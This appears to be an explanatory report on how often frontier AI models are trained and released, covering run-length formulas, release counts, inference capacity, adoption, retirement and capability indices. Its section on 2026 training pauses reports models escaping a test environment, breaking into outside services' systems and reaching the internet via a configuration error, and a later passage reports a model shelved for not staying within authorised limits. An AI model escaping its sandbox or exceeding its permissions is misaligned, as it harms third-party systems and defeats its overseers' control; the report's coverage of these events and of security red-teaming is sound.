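| Outside testing | OpenAI's first reasoning models | About six weeks |
| Latest training data to release | GPT-6.2 Astra | Six months |

The figure for Llama 3 comes from Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. Post-training is missing from the table because it has no natural end.

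Adding up the stages' durations would overstate the time between models, because the stages overlap. Experiments for the next model can run while the current one trains. Pretraining can also overlap with post-training. For example, Microsoft moved its reinforcement learning to newer versions of the base model as they became available. Microsoft AI says it aims to build a "hill-climbing machine", a process for repeatedly improving models, rather than any single model.

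Testing overlaps with training. From early August to mid-September 2024, OpenAI gave outside testers snapshots of its first reasoning models from different stages of training. It released o1-preview and o1-mini on September 12. Testing of the full version of o1 began in October, and OpenAI released it in December.

A model's knowledge cutoff, the date of the most recent information in its training data, helps estimate how long the later stages of development take. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, 2026, has a cutoff of May 18, according to TecAdmin. Its cheaper companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, has a cutoff of June 1, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released on November 9, has a cutoff in June. All three came out roughly five to six months after their cutoffs. That interval includes post-training and testing but may not include all of pretraining, because a developer can add recent text near the end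 of a run.

A developer can release models more often by starting work on the next one before finishing the last. If each model takes six months and the developer releases one every two months, three are in preparation at any time.

### The best length for a training run

Starting a training run earlier gives it more time but means using a smaller cluster and older methods, so a run that must finish by a fixed date has a best length. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) derives that length.

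Suppose effective computing power, which includes improvements in algorithms, grows continuously at a rate *g* per year. A run of *L* years then starts with only *e*^(−*gL*) times the capacity available on its final date, and the work it can do is proportional to:

**L × e^(−gL)**

The derivative with respect to *L* is *e*^(−*gL*) × (1 − *gL*). It is positive as long as *gL* is less than 1, so lengthening the run helps up to that point. Beyond it, an even earlier start loses more capacity than the extra time is worth:

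**best length = 1 ÷ g**

In this formula, *g* is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For tenfold growth, *g* is ln 10, or 2.3, and the best length is 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. Growth this fast is possible. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and methods that made each FLOP 2.5 times as useful every year would bring total growth to tenfold a year.

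The exact length matters little near the best point. With tenfold growth, runs that end on the same date compare as follows:

| Length of the run | Work done, relative to the best length |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 43% |
| 3 months | 88% |
| 5.2 months | 100% |
| 9 months | 83% |
| 12 months | 63% |

A three-month run does only 12% less work than a run of the formula's optimal length, and the developer can use its chips for something else during the first two months. Competition for chips therefore favours runs shorter than the optimum.

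#### Estimates for real developers

The result depends on which kinds of growth a developer would miss by starting early. Sevilla and colleagues used growth rates from before 2022:

| Growth included | Best length |
|---|---|
| Hardware per dollar | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months |

Growing budgets are a reason to delay a training run only if the developer can't add chips partway through. If it can, a run that starts early still benefits from later spending, and the best length returns to 3.6 years. Better algorithms still favour a late start because the developer may have to commit to a training method at the beginning. With all three kinds of growth and the option to add chips, the best length is 10.2 months.

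Epoch AI later updated the calculation for hardware and algorithms, assuming that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that hardware performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year. This gives a best training length of 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach 8.6 months around May 2027, although the interval for the date runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

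#### Do developers choose run lengths this way?

*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a 2023 study, found little sign that developers delay training runs to get better hardware. The longest of the 95 runs in its data lasted six months, which exceeded the strictest limit on run length (5.4 months with the growth estimates of the time) but none of the others. However, the runs used GPUs that were on average two and a half years old, and developers who had waited for better hardware would have used newer ones.

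The study also questions two of the formula's assumptions. Hardware improves in jumps, with a new generation every year or two, so a delay of a few weeks usually brings no better chips. And a developer can use its chips for other work after a run ends, so buying them late is less wasteful than the formula implies.

A reply to *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* defends the formula as an upper limit. Its author agrees that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late, but still expects a limit of about a year to hold. All known pretraining runs are much shorter than that, so the formula is more useful for ruling out very long runs than for predicting when the next model will be released.

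### Counting releases

Release counts vary widely because people define a new model differently. Sullivan (2026), writing for the magazine Fast Company, counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between January and September 22, 2026:

| Developer | First half of 2026 | Second half, to September 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One every 46 days | One every 26 days |
| OpenAI | One every 46 days | One every 51 days |

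Anthropic sped up considerably, while OpenAI slowed slightly. But the second period lasted only 84 days, so its averages correspond to about three Anthropic models and one or two from OpenAI. One more launch would change either company's average substantially. Sullivan also found that the time between completely new flagships had changed little at either company.

Release dates within each company's product range support this. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, Opus 4.8 on May 28, Opus 5 on July 24 and Opus 5.5 on September 22. These releases were 42, 57 and 60 days apart, so the Opus line did not speed up. The additional releases must have come from other lines, such as the more expensive Fable.

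OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, opened GPT-5.6 to all customers on July 9, and released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. These top models were 77, 56 and 75 days apart.

Intervals between releases are much shorter when several companies are counted together. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) describes a popular chart in which the average time between releases by OpenAI and Anthropic together fell from 73 days in 2023 to 18 days in 2026. The article adds at least 28 flagships from ten Chinese developers, which brings the interval to just over six days. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts the flagship text and reasoning models of seven companies and finds that releases were 38 days apart in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 14 in 2025.

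Segreto counted 24 releases in 2025, or about one per company every three and a half months. In the first half of 2026 there were 23, or about one per company every eight weeks. The 14-day interval doesn't mean that any company builds a model in two weeks.

The count also depends heavily on how a release is defined. *Plotting AI model release cadence*, a post from June 2026, counted only major public models and version changes. It found 24 from OpenAI and Anthropic since early 2023, while the chart that 新智元 describes has 42 since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The chart covers about three more months, but even at one release every 18 days, those months would add only five of the 18 extra models. By the stricter count, OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding up, but Google, Meta and DeepSeek were not.

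#### Why counts overstate redesign

A developer can turn one technical advance into several products at different prices. Sullivan gives the example of GPT-6 Sol and Luna, cheaper models that came out 19 days after GPT-6 Astra and used its advances. Counting all three as new models makes it look as though OpenAI redesigned its technology three times in less than three weeks.

Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner told Sullivan that AI companies also time releases to protect market share, win business customers and influence investors' expectations. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, a financial data company, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had to convince investors before their stock offerings that their spending could repeatedly produce improvements. Frequent releases help them make that case, whether or not each one uses a new base model.

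A count of releases can also miss a redesign. GPT-5.3 has the version number of a minor update, but OpenAI's measurements suggest that its pretraining had changed. A large improvement also attracts less notice when it arrives in many small steps. Epoch AI suggests that GPT-5 disappointed some users for this reason. It was far better than GPT-4, but people compared it with models released shortly before it.

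### How long a model stays in the lead

Another way to measure the pace is to count only the releases that set a record. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model has the highest score. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026, the lead had changed 17 times, and a model typically held it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, at just over three months.

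This measure excludes cheaper versions that are no more capable, but it still includes some releases that aren't new base models. For example, Epoch AI lists o3-pro as the next record holder after o3. OpenAI made o3-pro by letting o3 reason for longer, which is closer to a new setting than to a new model.

Small differences in score can also make the lead change more often than the underlying progress would justify. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ended o1's lead in March 2025 with a score of 144.6, compared with o1's 142.7. The 90% intervals for the two scores overlap, so Gemini 2.5 Pro may not have been better. It held the record for 16 days before o3 took it.

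### Ten days in November 2026

TecAdmin lists eight models that four developers released between November 9 and 18, 2026. Prices are in dollars per million tokens:

| Date | Model | Role | Input / output price |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 9 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | Top general model | 8 / 40 |
| November 9 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards | 8 / 40 |
| November 10 | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | Top reasoning model | 2 / 10 |
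| November 12 | Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Fast everyday model | 1.50 / 7.50 |
| November 16 | Alibaba's Qwen4-Max | Flagship | 1.50 / 4.50 |
| November 17 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Top model for coding and research | 8 / 40 |
| November 17 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | Efficient everyday model | 2 / 10 |
| November 18 | Google's Gemini 4 Neon | Faster model close to Carbon in quality | 3 / 15 |

The eight names refer to at most seven underlying models, since Fable and Mythos share one. Hydrogen, Neon and Sol are faster or cheaper companions to stronger models. That leaves four at the top of their developers' ranges. Their names and prices don't show how many have a new base model.

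Google's introductory prices for Carbon and the earlier Gemini 4 Argon were due to double on December 1, with no change to the models. Anthropic and OpenAI each charged 20% less for their new top model than for its predecessor.

Newer models were not always better. GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days after Fable 5.2, but Willison (2026) noted that it scored slightly lower on various tests.

Older models also remain available long after newer ones overtake them. OpenAI planned to shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, 16 months after its release. Anthropic planned to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months and promised to keep Fable 5.2 for at least a year. A business can therefore keep using one model while its developer releases several successors.

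### Training pauses in 2026

Developers also interrupted training for safety reasons in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for work that let them execute code.

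OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to secure its research environments and test them for weaknesses, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* mentions a second reason: early evidence that the Astra model might have reached OpenAI's highest risk level for cybersecurity.

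Reinforcement learning needs stricter security than pretraining because the models can run commands while they train.

When OpenAI announced the pause on August 18, it had already resumed smaller training jobs, but its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives August 28 as the end of that hold. The company said the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

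On August 31, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to control the pace of frontier development. But according to thezvi, the company wrote in its stock-offering documents that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

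OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and the agents found several ways to reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed these flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on October 1. This second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

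Neither pause stopped OpenAI from releasing models whose training was complete. GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out on September 22, two days after the second pause began. Any delay would have affected later models. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If the second pause delayed it by the full 11 days, OpenAI could have released it on November 6 without the pause.

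## How new models reach users

A developer can offer customers a finished model quickly because the data centers that will run it are usually already running its predecessor. The developer copies the new model's parameters to those data centers, and customers switch to it by changing the model name in their software.

### Copying the parameters

Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to TecAdmin. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.4 TB, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry in a little over three minutes. Each site or server that has a copy can pass it on, so the number of copies could double about every three minutes and reach 1,024 after ten rounds, or about half an hour.

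The chips then load the parameters into memory. One copy of Qwen4-Max would fill 13 GB200 GPUs, so a rack of 72 could hold a copy and have more than 80% of its memory left for customers' text. New post-training doesn't change the number or arrangement of the parameters, so the new version can run on the same software as the old one. A new base model may need different code, but engineers can prepare it while the model is training.

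Several companies can start selling a model on the same day. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 through its own apps and programming interface (API), and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Customers' programs name a model in every request, so switching often means editing one line, but sometimes it takes more work. Fable 5.2 always reasons before it answers and returns an error if a program tries to force it to use a particular tool. The two GPT-6.2 models don't accept the setting that turns reasoning off, though some earlier OpenAI models accept it.

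### How much text a training cluster could process

A cluster that has just finished training a model has plenty of capacity to run it, because each token takes only a third as many FLOP in inference as in training. If the model has *N* active parameters and trained on *D* tokens, the same chips at the same utilisation could process this much text in the time that training took:

**6 × N × D ÷ (2 × N) = 3 × D tokens**

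For Llama 3 405B on Meta's 16,384 H100s, that comes to 47 trillion tokens in 67 days, or 0.7 trillion per day. At 10,000 tokens per user per day, that would be enough for 70 million people.

In practice, the cluster would serve far fewer, because chips use much less of their arithmetic speed when they generate text.

### Why generating text is slower

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chips process all of the customer's text at once, much as they do in training. In decoding, they generate the answer one token at a time, and memory speed limits them as it does in reinforcement learning. Srivastava, Modi and colleagues, writing for the cloud company DigitalOcean, explain that for each new token the GPU has to read both the parameters and the KV cache, which holds the keys and values of the text so far.

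AMD's MI455X has 432 GB of memory and can read it at up to 23.3 TB per second, according to PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs*. Llama 3 405B would just fit on one MI455X at one byte per parameter. Generating each token requires reading all 405 GB, which takes 17 milliseconds, so a single customer would get at most 58 tokens per second. Generating 58 tokens takes 47 trillion floating-point operations, less than an eighth of what each of Meta's much older H100s did per second in training.

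The chip can do more useful work by generating text for many customers at once, because it then reads the parameters once and uses them for everyone's next token. But each customer's text has its own cache, which the chip also has to read:

**time per token = (size of parameters + number of requests × cache per request) ÷ memory bandwidth**

For Llama 3 405B, the cache takes up about 258 KB per token of text at one byte per number. Suppose a developer runs the model on eight MI455X chips and fills their memory completely. The chips can read all of it about 54 times per second, so each customer gets 54 tokens per second. The number of customers depends on how much text each request contains:

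| Tokens of text per request | Cache per request | Requests that fit | Tokens generated per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2.1 GB | 1,480 | 80,000 |
| 25,000 | 6.5 GB | 470 | 25,000 |
| 142,000 | 37 GB | 83 | 4,500 |

These are upper limits because the calculation ignores every delay except reading from memory. Many newer models store less per token, but longer texts still take up more memory.

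The 142,000 tokens in the last row are typical of coding agents. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* describes a test based on sessions that users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, agreed to share. The median request had 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output. Requests are this long because an agent's earlier work stays in its context, so most of the input is already in the cache. In one illustrative request, the model takes 234,900 tokens from the cache, processes 1,600 new ones and generates 390.

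Reusing the cache saves a lot of arithmetic, but operators have to store it between requests. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations strain the GPU's own memory, so operators have to move caches to the server's ordinary memory or disks and load them back efficiently.

Operators also give up some total output to deliver answers faster. According to Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO*, large batches make the best use of a chip but make each customer wait longer for the next token.

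Even in tests where response times don't matter, chips generate far fewer tokens than their peak arithmetic speed would allow. AMD reports that an MI455X generated 21,333 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1, which has 37 billion active parameters. That works out to about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, less than the 8-bit peak of an H100.

#### Cheaper chips for inference

A chip with modest arithmetic speed can therefore be a good choice for inference. The Russian article *Собственный ИИ-ускоритель Amazon Trainium3 обошёл Nvidia по экономике генерации токенов* (2026) reports a comparison by SemiAnalysis of Amazon's Trainium3 and Nvidia's GB300. Trainium3 has about 17% of the GB300's peak speed with 4-bit numbers and 60% of its memory bandwidth, but costs about 30% as much to own and run. Per dollar, Trainium3 provides twice as much bandwidth but only a little over half as much arithmetic.

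SemiAnalysis calculated the profit margin on serving GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at Z.ai's published price. The margin was 73.5% on Trainium3 and 53% on GB300, so the same tokens cost about 44% less to produce on Trainium3. The comparison assumed that each user received 135 tokens per second and that the hardware was busy 60% of the time. It covered only one model, and GB300 was sometimes faster at prefill.

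Chips from Groq and Cerebras hold data in memory built into the processor. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* puts the memory bandwidth of Groq's chip at 150 TB per second, more than six times the MI455X's. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft and Cloudflare have released models that choose from a list of fixed options instead of generating text, and Microsoft says its model runs 35 times as fast as GPT-6 Sol.

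### How fast inference capacity is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for peak computing capacity (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The estimate uses the Inference Performance Index from Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026).

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), another Russian article, describes the method. For each type of chip, Epoch AI estimates how many agent requests it could serve at once, each with 262,000 cached tokens and about 1,000 new ones. Epoch AI combines this with data on all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 and up to the second quarter of 2026. The 90% interval for the growth is 4.2 to 5.1.

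Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By mid-2026, they made up about 50% of the world's peak computing capacity but 73% of its estimated capacity for agents. In Epoch AI's model, one GB300 can do as much agent work as eight H200s.

The estimate describes what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it against the actual performance of GB300 chips running the model Kimi K3, the chips processed about half as many tokens as predicted. If every type of chip falls short by the same proportion, the growth rate is still correct. But the newest chips may fall further short, since developers have had less time to adapt their software. B300 and GB300 make up about 47% of the total, so if they alone delivered half the predicted amount, growth would be about 3.5-fold, still well above 2.6.

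A separate test suggests that Epoch AI may be underestimating the GB300's advantage. Nvidia reports that the GB300 supports up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 when running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The advantage per chip would be even larger, because a GB300 draws more power. But the 20-fold figure is Nvidia's best result, and requests in the test averaged only about 27,000 tokens.

Epoch AI expects growth in capacity for agents to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. If quarterly additions keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will eventually fall from 4.6-fold to 3.3-fold a year. The next chip generation also brings a smaller improvement. Epoch AI estimates that replacing a GB300 with Nvidia's VR200 increases capacity 2.2-fold.

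Demand may grow even faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* considers how much text the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model, with requests of 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 input tokens. It concludes that a compute shortage is likely soon if current trends continue, especially for agents with long contexts. The best models would then become more expensive, and everyday users would move to smaller ones, which Epoch AI expects to catch up quickly with today's best.

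A new model also gets only part of the world's computing capacity. Epoch AI points out that the leading developers don't use much of it. The rest probably goes to smaller developers, open models, and systems for tasks such as recommending products or generating images.

### Availability, trial and dependence

A model can be available to millions of people on its first day without many of them using it. Companies can try a model without building anything important on it. Figures for the spread of AI often measure only one of availability, use, trials and reliance.

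The best evidence on how quickly customers try new models comes from Vercel, whose AI Gateway passes requests from customers' software to hundreds of models. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* summarises Vercel's report for November 2026. Use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of release and has a half-life of about six weeks. If use kept falling at that rate, it would be at a quarter of its peak level 12 weeks after the peak.

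Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for just over 14% of spending on Vercel's AI Gateway in October, its first full month on sale, more than any other model. An open model can spread as quickly. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that GLM 5.2 was among the gateway's most used models two weeks after its release.

The half-life doesn't mean that customers abandon a model after six weeks. Total use of the gateway grew 29% in June alone. At that growth rate, a model whose share halved in six weeks would lose only about 29% of its actual volume. Many teams also keep older models for some of their work:

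| Model | Share of teams using it |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18% |

Haiku 4.5 was about a year old by then, and almost as many teams used it as used its successor. Teams that use several models count more than once.

Vercel's customers are software developers who have chosen a service that makes switching models easy, so they probably switch faster than most businesses. Customers with large workloads used more than 30 models on average and showed no loyalty to particular model developers, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*. These customers can easily try a new model for one task while still using others.

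The investor Tomasz Tunguz calculates that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a similar service, come from models below the state of the art. The six models that produce most of those tokens reach about 77% of the best models' performance, at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5. Counting tokens gives a lot of weight to cheap models, since customers can use them liberally, while Vercel's ranking by spending gives more weight to expensive ones. In June, open models processed 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but accounted for less than 4% of spending.

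Tunguz (2026) also estimates in *The AI Colander* that after five months, models keep anywhere from under 10% to about 40% of their customers, compared with about 90% for business software and 80% for Facebook and Instagram. A customer who leaves one model may have moved to a newer one from the same company, so these figures don't show that people are giving up AI.

Adoption across the whole economy is much slower. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of US firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on a Census Bureau survey. The survey measures whether firms use AI at all, so a firm that switches to a newer model does not change the result. Firms that have never used AI may first have to train staff and change how they work.

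Consumers often receive a new model without choosing it, and they can use it without knowing its name. According to TecAdmin, Google has made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default in AI Mode, the part of its search engine that answers questions with AI. Gemini 4 Neon replaced Argon for paying users of the Gemini app about five weeks after Argon's public release.

### Restricted and shelved models

Developers sometimes hold back a finished model, or offer it to only some customers, because of its abilities. The models released in November 2026 had very different access rules:

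| Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Anyone, including through a free API tier |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Cyber defenders from late October, all API customers from November 10, and only subscribers to the AI Ultra plan in the Gemini app |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | API customers and paying users of ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex, but not in ordinary ChatGPT conversations |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Organisations that pass Anthropic's checks for cybersecurity or life sciences work, and business customers through a security product |

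Mythos 5.2 has the same parameters as Fable 5.2, which Anthropic sells to everyone, so its limited availability is Anthropic's choice. Access to other models widened in stages. On September 3, OpenAI announced that it was launching GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would get access within days. Google also restricted Argon at first, then opened it to the public in October.

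Safeguards can also block users from some of a model's abilities after its release. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models at its highest risk level for cybersecurity and acknowledges that their safeguards block some legitimate security testing. Developers can relax such limits as they learn to target them better. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1.

Sometimes a developer decides not to release a model. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI did sell two other models from that series, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, but customers who wanted its top model had to keep using GPT-6 Astra until GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, about seven weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

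### Retirement

Developers also decide how long customers can keep using an old model. Every model on offer needs at least one copy of its parameters in chip memory, even if it receives few requests. Retiring a model frees that memory for newer ones.

Some retirements force customers to update their programs. In December 2026, OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and its mini, nano and pro versions, along with o3 and o3-pro. Programs that still request any of these models will then stop working. Google instead planned to send all requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash from December 1. Customers' programs can then keep running unchanged, but customers still need to check that the new model's answers are good enough.

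When a developer withdraws a model, the businesses that depend on it are affected most. A company may have spent months testing its instructions and software with one version, and has to repeat at least some of those tests with the next. Customers who download a model and run it themselves avoid this problem, because the developer can't withdraw their copies. None of the eight models in TecAdmin's November list can be downloaded.

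## How much capability each generation adds

A new model can be better than its predecessor because the developer used more computation, better methods, or both. The two gains multiply. If a developer trains with three times as many FLOP, and better methods make each FLOP three times as useful, the result is as good as a model that used the old methods and nine times as many FLOP. This combined quantity is called effective computation:

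**growth in effective computation ≈ growth in physical computation × growth in algorithmic efficiency**

If both factors triple every year, effective computation grows ninefold a year. How much of that gain each release contains depends on how often the developer releases a model:

| Time between releases | Gain per release at 9-fold yearly growth | Gain per release at 81-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
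| 12 months | 9 times | 81 times |
| 6 months | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |

If effective computation grows 9-fold a year, it grows by the fourth root of nine, or about 1.7-fold, every three months. A developer that moves from yearly to quarterly releases therefore delivers the same total gain in smaller steps. To triple effective computation with each release while releasing every three months instead of every six, it would need yearly growth to rise from 9-fold to 81-fold.

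The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI assumed when it calculated the best length for a training run, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, which means it doubles about every three months. The growth rate for algorithmic efficiency is much less certain than the one for training compute.

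### Why efficiency estimates differ

Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much computation an old method and a new one need for the same result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) discusses a 2024 estimate that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold in ten years, but finds that the gain could be as low as 20-fold for very small training runs:

| Source of improvement | Gain over ten years | Average gain per year |
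|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, 2024 estimate | 22,000 times | 2.7 times |
| Algorithms, in runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP | 20 times | 1.35 times |
| Hardware, by Moore's law | 32 times | 1.41 times |

The estimates differ so much because some improvements save more computation in large runs than in small ones. The biggest such improvement was the change from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. At 2023 levels of computation, this change accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. If the total gain were 1,000-fold, the Transformer would contribute a factor of about 145 and everything else a factor of 7. Most of the rest came from a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

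Both changes are several years old, so a ten-year average is a poor guide to progress in any recent year. The results also cast doubt on the simple formula for effective computation, which treats physical computation and efficiency as independent. If a method saves a larger share of computation in larger runs, part of the growth in efficiency depends on the growth in physical computation and would slow with it.

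Another approach uses test scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for models that match an earlier model's capability with less training computation. It also measures how much capability improved among models trained with similar amounts of computation, within a factor of about 1.4 of a reference level. Its data had too few models with comparable capability and very different amounts of training computation to test whether efficiency gains depend on scale.

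The estimated gain in capability also depends on what is measured. Epoch AI roughly estimates that reinforcement learning for reasoning let a model match an older one with about a tenth as much pretraining. That would appear as a large efficiency gain in a study of test scores, but not in a study of how well base models predict text.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One can also skip the inputs and measure how capable the finished models are. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by putting models on a common scale, even if they took different tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula behind a similar index, which Epoch AI built from mathematics tests:

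**chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))**

The slope describes how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. If the slope is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. Epoch AI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as on the main index. A point is therefore one twentieth of the difference in ability between those two models.

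Several estimates of the growth rate now exist, including two from versions of the index that developers use internally:

| Index | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's | Before April 2024 | About 8 points a year |
| Epoch AI's | After April 2024 | About 15 points a year |
| Epoch AI's | Since late 2024 | 14 points a year |
| OpenAI's version | Since August 2025 | 16.4 points a year |
| Anthropic's version | Since October 2025 | 1.9 times its earlier rate |

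Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the rate of 8 points is less reliable than the later rates. The figure for OpenAI comes from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article on the company's latest research data.

At 15 points a year, the best score rises by about two points in the seven weeks that a model typically holds the record. Individual releases vary. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Epoch AI, four points above GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had made available to all customers eight weeks earlier. Scores also differ by skill. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

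GPT-6 Astra came out 13 months after GPT-5 and scored 16 points higher, a rate of about 15 points a year. Public models have therefore improved quickly since 2024, but the pace has not clearly increased again, even though releases have become more frequent.

#### Did progress really speed up in 2024?

Releasing models more often can make progress look faster than it is. If a developer's best internal model improves by one point a month and it releases a model every six months, the newest public model is on average three months old and three points behind. Monthly releases would reduce the average gap to half a point, so public models would gain an extra 2.5 points during the switch even though research had not sped up.

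Epoch AI allowed for this by drawing straight lines between record scores, so that a period with many releases did not count as faster progress. It then fitted eight types of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted scores over the next six months. It did this for the main index, METR's time horizons, the mathematics index, and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning problems.

Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit was usually two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the first rising two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep accelerating fitted almost as well, so the data cannot show whether progress sped up just once in 2024 or began to accelerate continuously.

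Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers. Progress may have sped up less in other kinds of work.

The claim that progress has doubled in speed depends on the scale used to measure capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does. A rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160, so Epoch AI's two rates don't prove that models became more useful twice as fast.

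#### Anthropic's internal models

The estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks investigating the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration.

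The acceleration is much clearer when the data include unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace of progress. Anthropic's own estimate, made before METR added the latest internal models, was about 1.7.

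Anthropic's figure also compares the company's models with its own earlier ones, while Epoch AI follows whichever developer is in the lead. A company that starts behind can speed up for a while by catching up. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks catching up explains much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, where length is the time people need, not the time the model takes. It times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 50%, and its 80% horizon comes from the same curve.

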